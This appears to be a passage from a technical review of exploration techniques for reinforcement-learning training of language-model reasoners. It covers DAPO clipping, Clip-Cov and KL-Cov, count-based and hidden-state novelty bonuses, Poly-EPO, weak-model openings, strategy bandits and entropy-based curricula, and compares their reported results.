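to the objective, where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. GRPO normally uses 0.2 for both, while DAPO raises ε_high, typically to 0.28. A token with a probability of 1% that reached the limit on ten batches in a row would then end at 11.8% instead of 6.2%.

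The higher limit needs no extra computation, and several groups have found that it slows the loss of entropy. *Scaling Up RL* also reports less premature collapse with the higher limit. The effect on problem-solving is less certain. In Cui and colleagues' tests, performance improved early, then levelled off and declined as training became unstable. The DAPO-trained model that Wu and colleagues studied solved fewer Minerva and OlympiadBench problems in 256 attempts than its base model, so the higher limit does not reliably prevent narrowing.

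DAPO also discards groups in which every response gets the same reward, and samples more problems to replace them. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that this takes extra computation. If a model solves each problem in 0.5% of attempts, only about one in 25 groups of eight responses contains a success, so filling a batch takes about 25 times as many responses as it would without discarding. Discarding failed groups also doesn't make success on those problems more likely.

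### Protecting a few tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, act on the few tokens that lower entropy most. They score each sampled token by its contribution to the covariance between log-probability and advantage:

(ln p − average ln p) · (A − average A),

with both averages taken over the batch. Clip-Cov looks at tokens that score between 1 and 5, randomly picks enough of them to make up 0.02% of the batch, and leaves these out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens and penalises changes to their probabilities. It applies the penalty to 0.2% of tokens in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% in a 32-billion one.

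Rare tokens in wrong responses tend to get the highest scores. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token with a probability of 100%, in the only correct response out of eight, scores 0.3 · 2.65 = 0.80. A token with a probability of 0.1%, in a wrong response with an advantage of −0.58, scores 3.8. Of these two tokens, Clip-Cov could leave out only the rare one. It therefore resembles the method of Huang, Xu and colleagues, which protects improbable words such as "wait" in failed responses, but it lacks their filter against irrelevant words.

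Cui and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models and averaged their accuracy over seven mathematics tests:

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a raised upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov outperforms GRPO by 2.0 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger. About two-thirds of the larger model's gain comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose by about 15 points on each exam. These figures all measure single-attempt accuracy, so they do not show what happens at large k.

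*Not All Entropy Is Equal* compares six training methods, and different methods did best at different model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, KL-Cov had the best average accuracy over five tests, and it solved 94.0% of MATH500 problems within 64 attempts, compared with 92.6% for DAPO. Clip-Cov had the best average at 3 billion parameters, but in its 7-billion run, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000 and stayed near zero. Responses in that run reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed final answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

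The researchers suggest that the run became trapped once nearly every response failed. Most updates then had no reward differences to learn from and no tokens that met Clip-Cov's criterion, so nothing reversed the collapse. This explains the failure to recover better than it explains how the collapse began. A single run also cannot show how often Clip-Cov fails. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

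*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent, trained on a small budget, whose entropy collapsed at step 30. In later versions entropy exploded instead, and raising the upper clipping limit was not enough by itself to keep it stable.

### Counting final answers

Classic exploration bonuses are large for states or actions that the learner has rarely tried. Counting whole responses would be useless, because a model almost never writes the same 2,000 tokens twice. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers instead. Even with many samples, their base models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a mathematics problem on average. The bonus for answer a to problem x is

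b(x, a) = min(1, 1/√N(x, a)),

where N(x, a) is the number of times the run has produced that answer. As in UCB, the bonus shrinks with the square root of the count.

Song and colleagues also found that, on problems it had not solved, a model trained with ordinary GRPO gave fewer different answers than the base model did with the same number of samples. Over a long run, it also solved fewer of the training problems. GRPO makes no update from a group in which every response fails, so the loss of variety on unsolved problems apparently came from learning on solved ones.

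The plain bonus helped models solve more training problems but did not consistently improve test results. A gambler may have good reason to retry a poor slot machine because its payouts are noisy, but a checking program always gives the same verdict on the same answer, so a model has no reason to repeat a wrong one. Song and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer that has appeared fewer than four times and negative for one that has appeared more than four times.

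Another version ignores the past and penalises repetition within the current group of n responses:

b = −(number of other responses with the same answer) / n.

A model could satisfy the historical bonus by giving one rare answer eight times, or avoid the group penalty by giving the same eight answers in every round. Averaged over three runs, both versions still beat GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. The historical bonus with a constant gave the best pass@k in most settings, while the group penalty better preserved pass@k at larger k late in training. The tests stopped at 32 attempts, but many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found appeared only with more attempts.

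The group penalty modestly increased variety. Groups of eight responses to unsolved problems contained 5.4 different answers on average, compared with 4.8 under GRPO.

Counting answers takes very little computation, but it works only when problems have short answers that a program can compare. It also doesn't reward a new method that reaches a familiar answer. Song and colleagues also prove that, for a bandit with K arms that lead to only m different outcomes, regret can still grow in proportion to K unless learning about one arm carries over to others with the same outcome. With that carry-over, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(mT).

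### Measuring novelty in hidden states

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, look for novelty in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. They average the final layer's states over a response and compress the result into a vector h of 512 numbers. The bonus for response i is

bᵢ = hᵢᵀ M⁻¹ hᵢ, where M = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ.

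The sum runs over all responses in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. The bonus is large when hᵢ points in a direction that few other responses share.

This formula generalises a count-based bonus. Suppose every response had one of a few vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another. If n responses shared a vector, each would get a bonus of 1/(λ + n). With λ = 1 and a group of eight, seven responses with the same vector would get 0.125 each, and the eighth, with a different vector, would get 0.5. Real hidden states overlap, so similar responses count as partial repeats.

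On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the bonus prevented the usual loss at large k (many attempts per problem) on three mathematics benchmarks, but it slightly lowered accuracy at low k. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model solved in 256.

The base model gave lower probabilities to the new model's responses than to the GRPO model's. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign of novel behaviour, but clumsy or confused responses are also improbable. In a separate test, they used the same measure to choose varied responses from large pools. This helped with most pools but not with one sampled at high temperature, probably because incoherent text also looks novel.

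Choosing from a pool can be very useful when each check takes a lot of time or resources. With pools of 2,048 protein sequences, random selection took 240 checks on average to find one that a structure-prediction program rated as plausible, while selection by novelty took 6.7. The method doesn't reduce the computation needed for generation, because the model still has to generate the whole pool. Weaker language models gained little or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states are less informative.

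### Rewarding a varied set

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, score sets of responses instead of single ones:

score = average reward · (number of different methods / number of responses).

Another language model sorts the responses to each problem by method. A response's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of all sets.

Suppose three responses use method A and are right, and a fourth uses method B and is wrong. Poly-EPO with sets of three gives the set without B a score of 1 · 1/3 = 0.33, and each set with B a score of 2/3 · 2/3 = 0.44. The wrong response then gets an advantage of +0.03, and the right ones get −0.01 each. GRPO would give −1.73 to the wrong response and +0.58 to each of the others. Poly-EPO is optimistic in the classic sense because it can favour a method that has not yet succeeded, but it may keep favouring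 that method even if it never succeeds.

If training adds a bonus to the reward instead, a wrong response gains probability only if its bonus exceeds the average bonus by more than p/β, where p is the success rate and β is the bonus's weight. With bonuses between 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, this is impossible once p passes 50%. Orney and colleagues argue that an added bonus therefore stops encouraging exploration as the model improves. But an added bonus works better on problems where every response fails, because it still favours unusual attempts, while every Poly-EPO set scores zero and the model learns nothing.

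Orney and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with eight responses per problem. Models trained with GRPO, with or without an added bonus for rare methods, did worse than the base model once they were given as few as 32 attempts. Poly-EPO improved more with extra attempts and raised pass@k by up to 20%. On multiplication and polynomial equations, a 1.7-billion-parameter model found more than five times as many successful methods when trained with Poly-EPO as when trained with GRPO.

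The poor result for the added bonus conflicts with what Tuyls and colleagues found. The two experiments used different models, training problems and measures of novelty, so they do not show which form of bonus is better. Poly-EPO also has to run the judge on every problem at every step, and a model could learn to write responses that look different to the judge but are not.

The methods differ in what they use in place of a state count and in how long they remember it:

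| Method | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | Times the learner has picked an arm | Whole run |
| Song and colleagues, historical bonus | Appearances of a final answer | Whole run |
| Song and colleagues, group penalty | Copies of a final answer | Current group |
| Tuyls and colleagues | Responses with similar hidden states | Current group |
| *Poly-EPO* | Different methods, according to a judge | Current group |

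In the combination lock, an exploring agent succeeds because it remembers which actions it has tried. Of the language-model methods in the table, only the historical bonus keeps such a record. The others make each group more varied, but the model may try the same set again the next time it sees the problem.

### Starting from another model's first steps

A model can also explore more widely if it has to continue an unfamiliar beginning. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, had small models write solutions and kept only the opening steps. They cut each solution where the larger model's uncertainty about the text dropped most sharply. In 20% of cases during training, the larger model had to finish one of these solutions instead of starting from the problem alone. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

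| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| GRPO | 38.3% | 67.8% |
| GRPO with openings from Gemma-2-2B | 39.0% | 70.7% |
| GRPO with openings from Llama-3.2-1B | 38.2% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no training | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| GRPO | 40.1% | 69.3% |
| GRPO with openings from Gemma-2-2B | 40.1% | 71.2% |

The openings from Gemma recovered more than half of what GRPO had lost at 128 attempts without lowering pass@1, but both models stayed below their base models. Most of the openings were unhelpful or misleading. Better openings from Qwen models helped less, so Shen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the openings' unfamiliarity rather than good advice.

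The result depends heavily on the settings. Pass@128 was 67.9% when half of the training cases used an opening, almost the same as with plain GRPO, and 68.5% when all of them did. Cutting the solutions at random points gave 70.2%, so where they were cut mattered little. Chance differences between runs could partly explain this uneven pattern. The method adds little overhead, because the small models can write their solutions before training begins.

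### Asking for another strategy

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, found that Qwen2.5 models tend to use the same strategy each time they attempt a given problem. They grouped the models' responses by hidden state and identified five strategies that a short instruction could reliably bring out. On problems where every initial response had failed, switching to the best alternative strategy solved more of them than sampling additional ordinary responses. The researchers identified the best alternative in hindsight, so the result shows how much switching could help, not what a model would achieve by itself.

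Their training method, PSRA, treats the ordinary prompt and the five instructions as the arms of a bandit. For each problem it draws two responses per arm. It then allocates an average of ten more to the arms where they are most likely to produce a group with both successes and failures. The beliefs about success rates are beta distributions, as in Thompson sampling. Suppose the belief about an arm has parameters 1 and 3, which means an expected success rate of 25%, and both trial responses fail. The parameters become 1 and 5, and the chance of at least one success in k further attempts is

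k / (k + 5),

or 17% for one attempt and 50% for five. An arm with one success and one failure gets no further attempts, because its group already provides a learning signal. PSRA then trains the model to produce the successful responses without the instruction.

All the trained models in the comparison used an average of 22 responses per problem. PSRA raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average mathematics score from 33.9% to 36.9%, while GRPO reached 34.6%. LUFFY and BREAD, which use expert solutions, reached 35.0% and 34.9%, and HINT, which gives abstract hints, reached 35.7%. PSRA's lead over GRPO was smaller on models with 3 billion parameters (0.9 points) and 1.5 billion parameters (1.7 points). The lead generally grew with more attempts, up to the maximum of 128.

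PSRA also solved 26% of the held-out problems that the base model had failed 16 times, compared with 17% for GRPO. But 16 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 17% per attempt, so the base model might have solved many of these problems with more attempts.

### Choosing the order of problems

Variety can also guide a curriculum. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, sample several responses to each problem before training and group those with the same final answer. If P(C) is the probability of group C, the semantic entropy is

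H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

Eight differently worded responses with the same answer have a semantic entropy of zero. Training moves from problems with low semantic entropy to those with high semantic entropy. Semantic entropy is an imperfect guide to difficulty, because a problem also scores zero, and would count as easy, if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

Cao and colleagues combine this order with a penalty on changes to low-entropy tokens. They report better results than other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks, with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

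### Replication and rare successes

The best-replicated finding is that raising the upper clipping limit keeps entropy higher. Separate groups have found this in models with 7 billion or more parameters. A second group's results also support KL-Cov, but that group did only one run at each of two model sizes. The evidence for the answer and hidden-state bonuses, Poly-EPO, weak-model openings and strategy switching comes mainly from their designers, who trained models with at most 8 billion parameters.

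None of these experiments gives strong evidence that a method finds solutions the base model almost never samples. Keeping pass@256 at the base model's level preserves solutions that the model could already find. A bonus for rare answers can help a model try the 50 or so answers it usually gives to a problem, but only if the right one is among them or training on other problems makes the model more likely to sample it. The clearest cases of discovery are the programming puzzles and string games described earlier, where a dense reward or easier related problems gave the models successes to learn from.
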